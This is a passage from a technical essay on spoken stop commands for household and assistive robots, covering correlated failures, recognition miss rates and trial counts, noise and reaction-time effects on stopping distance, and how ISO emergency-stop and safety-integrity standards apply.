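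The 93.9% figure still assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the voice path is as likely to be intact when the person can't reach the button as when they can. In 10 of the 100 malfunctions, the person does not reach the button. If the voice path has failed in all 10, the total stays at 90%. If it is intact in all 10, the voice stops the robot in 98% of them and the total reaches 99.8%, the same as the careless estimate. The value of adding a spoken stop to a button therefore depends on whether the voice path still works when the button is out of reach. A shout could save someone pinned by an arm because the camera software mistook them for a cushion, but a shout processed by the ordinary software could not save someone pinned because a drive has run away. A designer should start with the rows of the fault list where the person can't reach the button.

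### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input, because the chance of that is the product of two small probabilities. The hope that a second way of stopping a robot will work when the first fails rests on the same reasoning.

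In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it ran on a million more. Any difference from the output of a thoroughly tested reference program counted as a failure.

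Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Copying probably doesn't explain the common faults, because all those in the first analysis involved versions from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

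The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the students had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. Avizienis thought a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. The UCLA group also reported that identical faults were rare in its own experiment. Knight and Leveson replied around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes these objections at length, though Knight and Leveson chose the passages.

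Knight and Leveson were right on the central point. The UCLA group had counted identical faults in the code, but a vote goes wrong when several versions fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. They also point to a study of 20 programs led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which used a method close to UCLA's, had Kelly on the team, and likewise found that failures were not independent. The complaint about using students carries more weight against the failure rates than against this finding, because programmers who make fewer mistakes may still make them in the same places. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found far fewer errors, and suggests that the use of students explains the difference.

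*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write and correct code by themselves, and found the same pattern. The 48 versions that passed the acceptance tests failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Voting still helped a good deal, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

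Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from 12 language models on 224 problems and found a smaller benefit. Voting among three or five programs gave only 43% or 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. In both studies, a backup with shared weaknesses still helped, but much less than a designer would predict by multiplying the failure rates.

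These experiments concern design mistakes in small programs, so they do not show how often a microphone and a motor drive fail together. Eckhardt's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* accepts that physical wear can produce independent failures, so duplicate hardware can be much more reliable than a single unit, but warns that the same does not automatically follow for software. The distinction favours a button with its own wires over a second program as a backup. It also makes it hard to believe that a spoken stop running on the main computer would fail independently of the motion software. The students' programs shared only a specification and still failed together, whereas the speech and motion software may share a processor, memory and a power supply.

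Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare. The designer of a robot can remove the shared part, which is a simpler remedy than the designer of voting software has.

### When the robot can still hear

A defender of spoken stops could object that the result depends entirely on the split of 40 and 60, which may be much more favorable in real robots. If most malfunctions are like the glass door or the wrong dance, and leave the robot able to hear commands, a spoken stop will usually work and will often be faster than finding a button or a phone.

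The objection is right about the value of a spoken stop, and the invented example can show how much it changes the numbers. The other figures stay the same, with 98% recognition when the path is intact and a button the person reaches 90% of the time.

| Malfunctions that leave the voice path intact | Voice alone stops | Voice and button together stop | Misses, compared with the estimate that assumes independence |
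|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in 100 | 39.2% | 93.9% | About 30 times as many |
| 90 in 100 | 88.2% | 98.8% | About 6 times as many |
| 99 in 100 | 97.0% | 99.7% | About 1.5 times as many |

Even if nine in ten malfunctions leave the voice path working, the careless estimate is wrong by a factor of six. It is accurate only when almost no malfunctions affect the voice path. Nobody has published the share of household robot malfunctions that do, but a maker could estimate it by counting the faults in its own repair records that would have disabled the command.

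In the first design, the robot also has to do more than hear the command, so the designer should count a malfunction as harmless to the voice path only if the language model would still act on the command. The designer has much better grounds for counting malfunctions that leave hearing intact as harmless in the second and third designs, because no component has to determine whether the robot should stop.

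The order in which people try to stop the robot also matters. Someone whose robot misbehaves mildly may first press pause in an app and shout only if that has no effect. If the app's command passes through the same computer and motion controller as the spoken command, its failure is a sign that the spoken command will fail too. Suppose that, in the invented example with 40 intact cases, the app stops the robot in 35 of those 40 and in none of the other 60. The robot is still moving in the remaining 65 malfunctions, and the voice path is intact in only five of them. A spoken command that works in 39% of all malfunctions would then work in about 7.5% of those in which the person shouts. It would work more often if the app had failed for an unrelated reason, such as a phone left in another room.

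## Measure how often the word is recognised and how long the robot keeps moving

To calculate how often a spoken stop will fail, a designer needs to measure how often a properly working robot recognises the word and how long it keeps moving after someone says it. A robot with a high miss rate can still succeed in a handful of trials, and an average delay can hide the slow responses that hurt people.

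### Misses and false stops share a threshold

One threshold controls both misses and false stops, so a miss rate means little without the number of false stops at the same setting. A robot that halted at every sound would never miss a command. In an invented example, a robot with a threshold of 0.5 misses 2 commands in 100 and halts falsely four times a day. With a threshold of 0.9, it misses 15 in 100 and halts falsely once a week. Its maker could advertise 98% recognition and one false stop a week, both from real tests, even though the robot can't achieve both at the same threshold.

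Many recognisers give each transcription a confidence score, and designers set a threshold below which the system rejects a command. The scores need to be checked against recordings before a threshold of 0.9 can be taken to mean that nine in ten accepted commands are correct. Confidence tends to drop in noise, so a fixed threshold may reject more stop commands when a malfunctioning robot is banging against furniture than it did in a quiet laboratory.

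*Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (Oh, Jung and Kim, 2025) describes a Doosan arm that assembles a seven-piece puzzle cube and takes spoken commands in Korean. The software sends sound to Whisper in one-second pieces and compares the transcript with the commands for start, stop and retry. It accepts a command only if the confidence is above 0.9 and the text is within two edits of the expected spelling, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character.

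The same limit applies to all three commands, although mistakes with them have very different consequences. A false "start" can set the arm moving next to someone's hand, which justifies a strict limit. For "stop", the dangerous mistake is rejecting a real command, so a more lenient limit would be safer.

The spelling allowance has the opposite effect, because it lets more words through. In English, two edits are enough to turn "stop" into "top", "so" or "to". The Korean command, *meomchwo*, has two written syllables, so if the software counts syllables, any other two-syllable word passes the spelling check and only the confidence limit prevents a false stop. The check is much stricter if the software counts Roman letters.

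It is still useful to allow for some transcription errors when the software matches text. *From Woofs to Words* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, simulated bad transcription by altering each character of the user's replies with a probability of 0.3. The performance of a system that looked for exact keywords collapsed, while a system that used a language model lost only 5.2% in accuracy. At that error rate, all four letters of "stop" would be left unchanged about 24% of the time (0.7 to the fourth power). A keyword spotter avoids this problem because it scores the sound directly instead of transcribing it.

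If the one-second pieces don't overlap, a half-second word will fall across a boundary half the time, and the recogniser will receive two fragments. The recogniser also can't start on a piece until it is complete, which can be up to a second after the word ends and is half a second on average.

Oh and colleagues report 100% accuracy for the word for "stop" and 94% for the word for "start", but they don't give the number of trials for "stop". The average response to "stop" was 1.2 seconds, including the time the arm takes to slow down. They also write that all emergency stops take effect within 100 milliseconds. That may be true once the command has reached the arm's controller, but it can't be the usual delay from the spoken word if the recogniser first waits half a second for the sound.

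Recognisers can also report words when nobody has spoken. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on several collections of noise without speech and found invented text in 63% to 95% of the clips, depending on the collection. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study that found 40.3%. The invented text often consists of acknowledgements, fillers and phrases from subtitles, and is rarely a command, so these percentages aren't false-stop rates. An invented acknowledgement could still be dangerous on a robot that resumes when someone says "okay", as the arm at Chulalongkorn University does. That arm uses a different recogniser, so the percentages don't apply to it, but anyone who rebuilt it with Whisper should test for this.

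The threshold can depend on whether the robot is moving. Marge and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a recogniser should treat "stop", "wait" and "no" as more likely once a robot has started to move, which in practice means accepting those words on weaker evidence. The recogniser then relies on the robot's own record of whether it is moving, which a stuck encoder can make wrong. The lenient setting should therefore be the default, and the robot should tighten it only when it has good evidence that it is standing still.

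### Three people, one word each

A claim that a spoken stop is reliable can rest on little evidence, as tests of the Chulalongkorn arm show. In a trial that Sangchai and colleagues reported in December 2025, three people spoke 30 commands to the arm's cloud recogniser. Most were sentences such as "Move the arm to the home position, execute", and each person said "stop" only once. The system recognised it all three times. When the arm was moving, it took an average of 1.41 ± 0.14 seconds to respond to a spoken stop, but the researchers don't say how many times they tested this, or whether they timed it from the beginning or the end of the word.

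From this they conclude that the system detects its safety words "reliably in all trials", and that a delay under 1.5 seconds proves such a robot can work "without compromising hardware safety protocols". The average accuracy of 97.9% supports them less than it seems to, because it counts correct words, and nearly all of those come from the long sentences. A 15-word instruction with one mistake still scores 93%, while a one-word command with one mistake scores zero.

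The average may also hide a failure that would matter for stopping. The third participant's score of 95.2% is possible only if one of the 30 commands scored zero. Either the system lost a whole command or someone counted a blank cell as a failure. A lost command would be much closer to a missed "stop" than a wrong word in a long sentence would be.

Three successes in a row are weak evidence that a recogniser is reliable, because one that missed half of all stop commands would still recognise three in a row one time in eight.

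### How many trials are enough

If the true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a faultless run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For three trials the limit is 63%, so the Chulalongkorn result is compatible with an arm that fails to respond to six in ten stop commands. The arm probably performs much better, but three trials are too few to show it.

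Other tests of spoken stops are larger, though still small. In *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (Telkes, Angleraud and Pieters, 2023), one non-native English speaker said each of 16 commands ten times in quiet and ten times against noise like that of a busy restaurant. The system recognised "stop robot" and "stop execution" every time in both conditions, but recognition of "open tool" and "close tool" fell to seven out of ten in the noise. The result suggests that stop phrases can be recognised more reliably in noise than other commands, but only one speaker was tested.

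*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) tested a light arm mounted on a wheelchair. A small detector on a laptop listens continuously for "stop" and sends it straight to the arm's controller, without a network or a language model. Members of the laboratory said "stop" 20 times while the arm was moving towards its target, and it halted every time. The paper reports no count of false stops, so the detector's threshold may have been very lenient. A study with wheelchair users is still to come.

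| Trials without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | "Stop" in Sangchai and colleagues' test |
| 10 | 26% | "Stop robot" in noise in Telkes and colleagues' test |
| 20 | 14% | "Stop" in Xiao and Cossovich's test |
| 90 | 3.3% | Sangchai and colleagues' test, if all 90 spoken commands had been "stop" |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | A test that could show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 |

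If a long run of trials has no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. At one trial every 20 seconds, 3,000 trials take about 17 hours, which is a modest amount of testing for a company that sells robots. Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on the safety requirements.

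The trials also have to resemble real use. Three thousand commands from one engineer in one room show only that the robot recognises that engineer in that room. If a recogniser understands 95 people out of 100 perfectly and never understands the other five, its average miss rate is 5%, but those five people can never stop the robot by voice. Testers should therefore use many speakers, publish the results by group, and treat each speaker, rather than each trial, as a separate piece of evidence.

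A tester may also wrongly record a successful stop if the robot happens to pause just after someone says "stop". Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, quote Japanese researchers who listed five reasons why an industrial robot may stand still, including a pause in its program and the end of its task, and found that operators had difficulty telling them apart. Testers can run trials in which nobody speaks to measure how often the robot pauses on its own, and can check its log to see whether a command arrived.

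### Noise and distance

The signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), compares the power of speech and noise at the microphone. At 0 dB they are equal; at 10 dB the speech has ten times as much power. In *Assessing Traditional and Deep Learning Voice Recognition Models for Reliable Control*, Kolanur, Khyadad and colleagues (2026) trained a small recogniser for an Omron factory arm on two words, "pick" and "place". It was right 93% of the time at 20 dB, 89% at 10 dB and 84% at 5 dB. With only two commands, guessing would be right about half the time, so 84% is worse than it sounds. Below 5 dB, the noise covered the brief "p" at the start of each word and the recogniser confused the two words. Other people's conversation also caused failures. The voices were synthetic, and the researchers did not test "stop", which they list as a command to add later.

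Speech recognition can get much worse when the noise is as strong as the speech. *The Talking Robot* (2026) tested Whisper on computer-generated speech with added artificial noise. Whisper got 0.1% of characters wrong with no noise, 7.6% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, and 35.8% at 0 dB, where the noise and speech had equal power. At −5 dB, where the noise had about three times the power of the speech, it got 64.5% wrong. A system can therefore do well in a test with moderate noise and still fail when the noise is a little louder.

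Distance also makes the command harder to recognise. In the open, a voice loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so a command that is 10 dB above the background noise from one metre away is about 2 dB below the same noise from four metres. Indoors, reflected sound reduces this loss, but the echoes blur the word. In Oh and colleagues' test, accuracy for "start" stayed above 95% up to 1.5 metres and fell to 87% at 2 metres. A person standing back from a thrashing robot may be more than 2 metres away.

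Ordinary movement and noise may hardly affect speech recognition if the microphone is suitable and the person speaking is nearby. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes a laboratory test of a small robot called Teleco, done before the researchers took it to the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. The character error rate was 6.71% with the robot either still or turning back and forth, and 7.18% with loud background noise. A hand-held microphone did slightly worse, at 7.87%. But the test used one person about a metre away, and a robot that turns smoothly makes much less noise than one that is hitting the floor.

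### The robot's own motors and voice

A robot's microphones are often closer to its motors than to the person speaking. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?*, a survey of speech recognition in robots, gives the example of NAO, a small humanoid whose microphones are near its cooling fans. *Building for Speech* (2023) reports that filters that remove such noise also remove part of what the person says.

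Filtering can still help a great deal. Lagacé, Ferland and Grondin (2023), in *Ego-noise reduction of a mobile robot using noise spatial covariance matrix learning*, recorded less than two minutes of a robot's noise, learned the directions from which it reached the microphones, and cut the word error rate by 55% in some cases. *Augmenting Bottleneck Features of Deep Neural Network Employing Motor State* (2018) describes filters that look up the robot's current motion command and subtract a stored recording of the noise that motion usually makes. If a motor drive runs away, the joint no longer follows its command, so such a filter will subtract the wrong noise. Filters that use measured motor data should perform better if the sensors still work.

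A talking robot's microphones also pick up its own voice, which can make a spoken command harder to recognise. In *A Near-Real-Time Processing Ego Speech Filtering Pipeline Designed for Speech Interruption* (2024), 11 students had to interrupt a humanoid robot called Pepper by voice while it was giving them directions to the wrong shop. A designer could test "stop" in the same way while the robot apologises or asks a question, since many household robots will be talking when someone wants them to halt.

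### Voices the recogniser handles badly

Someone with a robot's arm pressing on their chest may only be able to whisper. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) used recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper. One version of the Whisper recogniser got 1.5% of the words wrong in normal speech and 11.5% in whispered speech. When a speech detector selected which audio to pass to Whisper, the error rate for whispered speech rose to 42.9%, and almost all of the errors were missing words. The error rates of several other recognisers, including those from Google and ElevenLabs, changed by less than one percentage point, so a robot maker can largely avoid this problem by choosing and testing the recogniser and detector.

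Tests with whispered speech don't show how well the recogniser handles shouting, which raises the pitch and stretches the vowels. Testers need recordings of real shouts, preferably from people who have been startled, because an actor's calm "stop" resembles the speech engineers used to train the recogniser.

Unfamiliar accents had a modest effect in one simulation. *Audio-Language-Action Models with Direct Speech Conditioning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) fed spoken instructions directly to a robot-control model. With accents absent from its training, the share of tasks it completed fell from 89.2% to 85.4% on one set and from 86.0% to 84.8% on another. These figures measure completed tasks rather than recognised words, and a robot can sometimes complete a task after mishearing part of the instruction, which isn't possible when the command is a single word.

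Short commands are also harder to recognise because the recogniser has no surrounding sentence from which to guess an unclear word. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) found that recognisers with low error rates on standard tests often fail on short utterances where mistakes have serious consequences. Its examples were US street names, many of which are rare, so recognisers may do better with "stop". The finding is still a good reason to distrust a supplier's general accuracy figure.

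Recognisers also do worse with older people in noisy homes, particularly when the speech is hesitant or monotone, according to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026). The paper recommends short, clear words such as "stop" and a confirmation step before safety-critical actions. Confirmation makes sense before a robot lifts someone out of bed, but confirming a stop command would delay the halt and require a person who is hard to understand to make themselves understood twice.

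*Talking to Robots* (Pekarek-Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) found that recognisers with similar scores on standard tests differed widely in how well they recognised speech from children and people with speech impairments. The study used eight sets of recordings, including one of children with a cleft lip and palate speaking syllables, short words and sentences in speech therapy. A maker who picks a recogniser by its standard test score could therefore choose one that works badly for the people most likely to live with an assistive robot.

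A recognition error can also turn one instruction into another. *When Robots Mishear Us* simulated such errors in existing safety tests for robots controlled by AI models, and found that they can lead a model to accept and carry out harmful instructions. Because the errors were simulated, the results don't show how often they happen in practice. Testers should record what the robot did after each missed stop command, because a robot that ignores "stop, not there" is less dangerous than one that mishears it as an instruction to go there.

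### From delay to distance

A robot that recognises every command can still hit someone before it halts. The arm keeps moving while the software processes the word, and the distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 0.25 metres per second, the limit a 1986 US standard set for a robot's slow mode, the Chulalongkorn arm would travel 35 centimetres during its 1.41-second delay. At 1 metre per second, it would travel 1.41 metres. The person's reaction time adds to this distance. So does braking, unless the researchers' measurement already included it.

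The designer should plan for slow responses as well as the average. If the "plus or minus 0.14" is a standard deviation and the delays are normally distributed, roughly one response in 40 takes longer than 1.69 seconds. During such a response, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels more than 28 centimetres further than it would during an average one.

Recognising the word probably accounts for little of the delay. Kolanur and colleagues' recogniser took about 85 milliseconds per command on an ordinary laptop, and two widely used programs, Vosk and Kaldi, took 62 and 110 milliseconds. The rest of the delay comes from waiting for the end of the speech, sending sound to a server, passing messages between programs, and braking.

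Designers can shorten the delay by removing the server, as Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair arm shows. Its median delay was 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the last movement of a joint, in which time an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels about 5 centimetres. Half of the trials took longer, and a heavier arm would be harder to stop. The measurement also excludes the time it takes to say the word. If that is 0.4 seconds, the arm travels another 10 centimetres.

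### How fast people react

Before anyone speaks or presses a button, they have to notice that something is wrong. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the total time into three parts:

*T* = *T*ₚ + *T*_d + *T*ₘ

Here *T*ₚ is the time to perceive the movement, typically 50 to 200 milliseconds, *T*_d is the time to decide whether it is dangerous, and *T*ₘ is the time to move the hand to the button. For the last part they use Fitts' law, a formula for the time people need to reach a target:

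*T*ₘ = *I* × log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

*D* is the distance to the button, *S* is its size, and *I* is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. A button 5 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres away would take between 0.24 and 0.41 seconds to reach.

The decision to say "stop" involves a threshold, much like the recogniser's. A person who reacts to every odd movement will stop the robot needlessly, and one who waits for certainty may wait too long. Helander and colleagues note that pressure to "keep the line moving" makes workers wait for stronger evidence. A spoken stop therefore has to pass the person's threshold before it reaches the recogniser's.

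They also ran a pilot experiment with nine men. A robot arm moved to a target and back in series of 20 to 30 movements. Three times in each series it went too far, and the man had to hit a large button. Reaction time fell from about 400 milliseconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second to 250 at 45, probably because a fast overrun is easier to see. The arm still travelled further at the higher speed, 10.9 centimetres compared with 6. These men knew that the arm would overrun and had practised with the button, so someone in a kitchen will probably be slower.

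In an earlier Japanese experiment, by Sugimoto and colleagues in 1984, people pressed a button on a handheld controller to raise a robot's arm, but the arm unexpectedly moved towards them. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it. The two American accounts of the experiment differ on how they did so. In the conference paper by Helander, Karwan and Etherton, they pushed a stop button, but in Helander and Karwan's longer report, 11 people released the button they were already holding. This matters because letting go is quicker than reaching for something else.

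The table lists these results beside the delays of the three voice systems. The button times start when the arm malfunctions, while the voice times start only once the person is speaking or has finished.

| Measurement | Time | Travel at 0.25 m/s | Travel at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, US pilot with the arm at 0.25 m/s | 0.31 s | 8 cm | 31 cm |
| Button, Japanese experiment, average | 0.53 s | 13 cm | 53 cm |
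| Button, Japanese experiment, average plus two standard deviations | 1.42 s | 36 cm | 1.42 m |
| Voice, Xiao and Cossovich, median | 0.21 s | 5 cm | 21 cm |
| Voice, Oh and colleagues, average | 1.2 s | 30 cm | 1.2 m |
| Voice, Sangchai and colleagues, average | 1.41 s | 35 cm | 1.41 m |

None of these experiments timed the same people with both a button and a voice command, so any comparison must combine results from different robots and tasks. If a person takes 0.3 seconds to notice the danger and start speaking, and 0.4 seconds to say "stop", each voice time increases by 0.7 seconds. The wheelchair arm would then take about 0.9 seconds to stop and travel 23 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second. At the same speed, the Chulalongkorn arm would take 2.1 seconds and travel 53 centimetres, if its researchers started timing at the end of the word.

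The Japanese researchers used their result to recommend a speed limit. They took a slow reaction time of 1.42 seconds and assumed that a worker's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm. They chose 14 centimetres per second because the arm would travel just under 20 centimetres in that time. By the same calculation, if the worker had to say "stop" to a system with the Chulalongkorn arm's delay, the reaction and the delay would total about 3.2 seconds, and the arm would have to slow to 6 centimetres per second to stay within the same distance. With the wheelchair arm's delay, it could move at nearly 10 centimetres per second.

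People may stand closer than these calculations assume. Helander and Karwan describe experiments in which Mitsuo Nagamachi asked students to stand as near to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 1.3 centimetres when the arm moved at 14 centimetres per second, and 19.5 centimetres when it moved at 46. At the slower speed, an arm would travel more than the median distance during even the wheelchair arm's short delay. At the faster speed, it would travel more than three times the median distance during the Chulalongkorn arm's delay. People outside a laboratory may behave differently from these students. Helander and Karwan raise that doubt about another of Nagamachi's experiments, in which students judged whether it was safe to reach under an arm while it paused.

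Shouting is faster than pressing a button only if the button is far enough away. If a person walks towards the button at 1.5 metres per second and takes 0.3 seconds to hit it once it is within reach, a spoken stop with the wheelchair arm's delay is faster when the button is more than about half a metre beyond reach. With the Chulalongkorn arm's delay, that distance rises to about 2.3 metres.

That comparison assumes that the robot recognises the first shout. If it doesn't, the person has to notice that nothing has happened before shouting again. With a delay of 1.41 seconds, a second "stop" can't take effect until about 3.6 seconds after the person started the first one, and an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 90 centimetres in that time. The second attempt may also fail, because an accent or motor noise that caused the first miss will still be there.

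## Compare the results with what safety standards and laws require

To judge whether a spoken stop is good enough, a designer needs a requirement to compare the measured misses and delay with. Technical standards supply most of the detail, and laws set broader duties. Fismen (2025), who works for a company that makes safety sensors, writes in *A beginner's guide to safe human-robot collaboration* that many regions do not legally require outside certification, but business customers demand it anyway. Her point applies more to warehouses than to families, who rarely ask for a certificate. In the European Union, a maker who follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has recognised for a particular law) can presume that the product meets the matching legal rules.

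### Whether a voice can count as an emergency stop

ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, lists the parts a person may operate to trigger the stop. According to BG RCI's *Not-Halt- und Not-Aus-Einrichtungen* (2024), guidance from a German accident insurer, these are wires, ropes, bars, handles, buttons that are easy to press with the palm and, in special cases only, uncovered foot pedals. The list doesn't include voice, and ISO defines an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device", so a spoken command can't be the emergency stop that the standard requires.

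A maker may still be able to add a spoken stop to a robot that already has an emergency stop button. The closest comparison is the touchscreen, which specialists discuss in Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024). Three engineers from the sensor maker Sick rule out a touchscreen as an emergency stop device because it lacks the required contact that the push itself forces open, and because it can lose power or be reprogrammed. A speech recogniser has the same problems. Luiz Shida of IDEC agrees that a touch panel or remote control may not replace the required device, but thinks it may serve as an extra way to trigger it, because ISO 13850 doesn't say that the person has to operate the device directly. His reading would also allow a spoken stop as an extra trigger.

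The table compares a button with two of the designs for a spoken stop. The entries for speech follow from how the parts connect.

| Requirement in ISO 13850 | Button | Keyword on the main computer | Separate spotter on the safety circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human action starts it | Yes | Yes, unless the robot needs a wake phrase first | Yes |
| Available at all times | Yes | No, since a frozen computer disables it | Only while the spotter works, though its failure can stop the robot |
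| Overrides all other functions | Yes | Only if the motion software obeys | Yes |
| Stays in force until someone resets it by hand | Yes, the button latches | Only if the maker adds a manual reset | Yes, if the safety circuit has a manual reset |
| Manually actuated | Yes | No | No |
| Red, on a yellow background if there is one | Yes | Nothing to see | Nothing to see |

Some of the smaller rules also expose weaknesses in a spoken stop. ISO 13850 advises against putting text on the button, and IDEC's *ISO13850* explains that a worker who can't read the words might hesitate. A spoken stop also depends on language, since a visitor has to know which word the robot recognises and in which language. For wireless or detachable controls, the standard requires at least one emergency stop device to be always available on the machine itself, and the maker must prevent people from confusing a live device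 with a dead one, for example by lighting up the live one. A spoken stop invites the same confusion, because a robot with a muted microphone usually looks exactly like one that is listening.

Carnegie Mellon students gave their backpack-worn robot a physical stop even though it was normally controlled by voice. *Collaborative Cyborg Backpack Platform (CoBorg) Standards Presentation*, by D'Ascoli, Lord-Fonda and colleagues, shows both a voice stop and a pull cord. The cord, a red emergency cord from a treadmill, replaced a push button that was awkward to use.

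ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to other safeguards, so even a button that worked perfectly would not be the robot's main protection. BG RCI reserves it for risks that nobody could foresee or that other protective measures could not reduce. The designer therefore first has to limit the robot's force and speed and add guards or sensors, and the maker can't justify a faster arm on the grounds that the user can tell it to stop.

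ISO 13850 sets no maximum delay in seconds, because a delay that is harmless on a slow, light arm may be fatal on a fast, heavy one. The designer has to judge the delay by how far the robot travels before it stops, although there are numerical grades for failures.

### Grades for how rarely a safety function may fail

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to meet at least performance level c or safety integrity level (SIL) 1. Performance levels run from a, the least demanding, to e, and come from ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. SILs run from 1 to 4 and come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. Both grades include a limit on dangerous failures, which leave the safety function unable to work when someone needs it.

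| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Failures per demand for the same SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| None | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

IEC 61508 has two scales because some safety functions go unused for years and others run all the time. The per-demand scale gives the chance that a function fails when it is needed, and it applies to functions needed no more than once a year, such as a relief system in a chemical plant. The per-hour scale applies to functions in frequent or continuous use, and it is the only one ISO 13849-1 uses.

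Measuring that a recogniser misses 2% of stop commands doesn't justify advertising the spoken stop as SIL 1, the minimum for an emergency stop, even though a failure rate of 0.02 per demand falls within the SIL 1 band.

Machine builders use the hourly scale, and converting a miss rate to that scale depends on how often people need to stop the robot by voice, so the same recogniser can get different ratings. If they need to stop it once a year, a 2% miss rate produces 0.02 / 8,760, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, missed stops per hour, which is in the band for level c. If they need to stop it once a month, the figure is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is level a. At once a day, it is 8.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is too high for any level.

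The hourly figure describes how often equipment breaks, which is different from how often working equipment gets the answer wrong. Take an emergency stop at the weakest end of level c, with three dangerous failures per million hours, and suppose someone tests it once a year and repairs any fault. The average chance that it has already failed when a person presses the button is about

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 1.3%

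The calculation divides by two because a failure occurs, on average, halfway between tests. The result is close to the recogniser's 2%, but the owner can reduce it to about 0.11% by testing monthly. Testing a recogniser every month will reveal a dead microphone, but a recogniser that misses 2% of commands when everything works will still miss 2% after the test.

The 2% miss rate also comes from a robot that was working properly. In the invented example where 60 of every 100 malfunctions disabled the voice path, the miss rate was 60.8%, about six times the upper limit for SIL 1.

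These grades cover only the equipment, so a button can have an excellent grade even when its user is pinned out of reach. That gap doesn't justify giving the recogniser a grade whose requirements it hasn't met.

### What a grade requires besides a low number

Engineers distinguish random failures, such as a worn contact, from systematic ones, which result from a mistake in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. The hourly bands apply to random hardware failures. For systematic failures, the standards require a controlled process, with written requirements, reviews, tests and a check of every later change. Most missed words are systematic failures, since the accent or motor noise that caused the miss will usually still be present at the next attempt. For a trained recogniser, the process would have to cover the training recordings as well as the program, because a gap in the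 recordings has the same effect as a mistake in the code.

The designer also has to show that the system can detect its own failures. An assessment under ISO 13849-1 combines the structure of the circuit, the expected life of its parts, and diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. A check can find a broken microphone cable, but designing one that detects a missed command is much harder because it would have to recognise the word that the recogniser missed.

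According to BG RCI, an emergency stop must meet at least category 1, which is a single channel built from well-tried components. A button, a relay and some wire can meet this. ISO 13849-1 does not count microprocessors as well-tried components, so a speech recogniser would also need a more complex structure, with regular automatic tests or a second channel.

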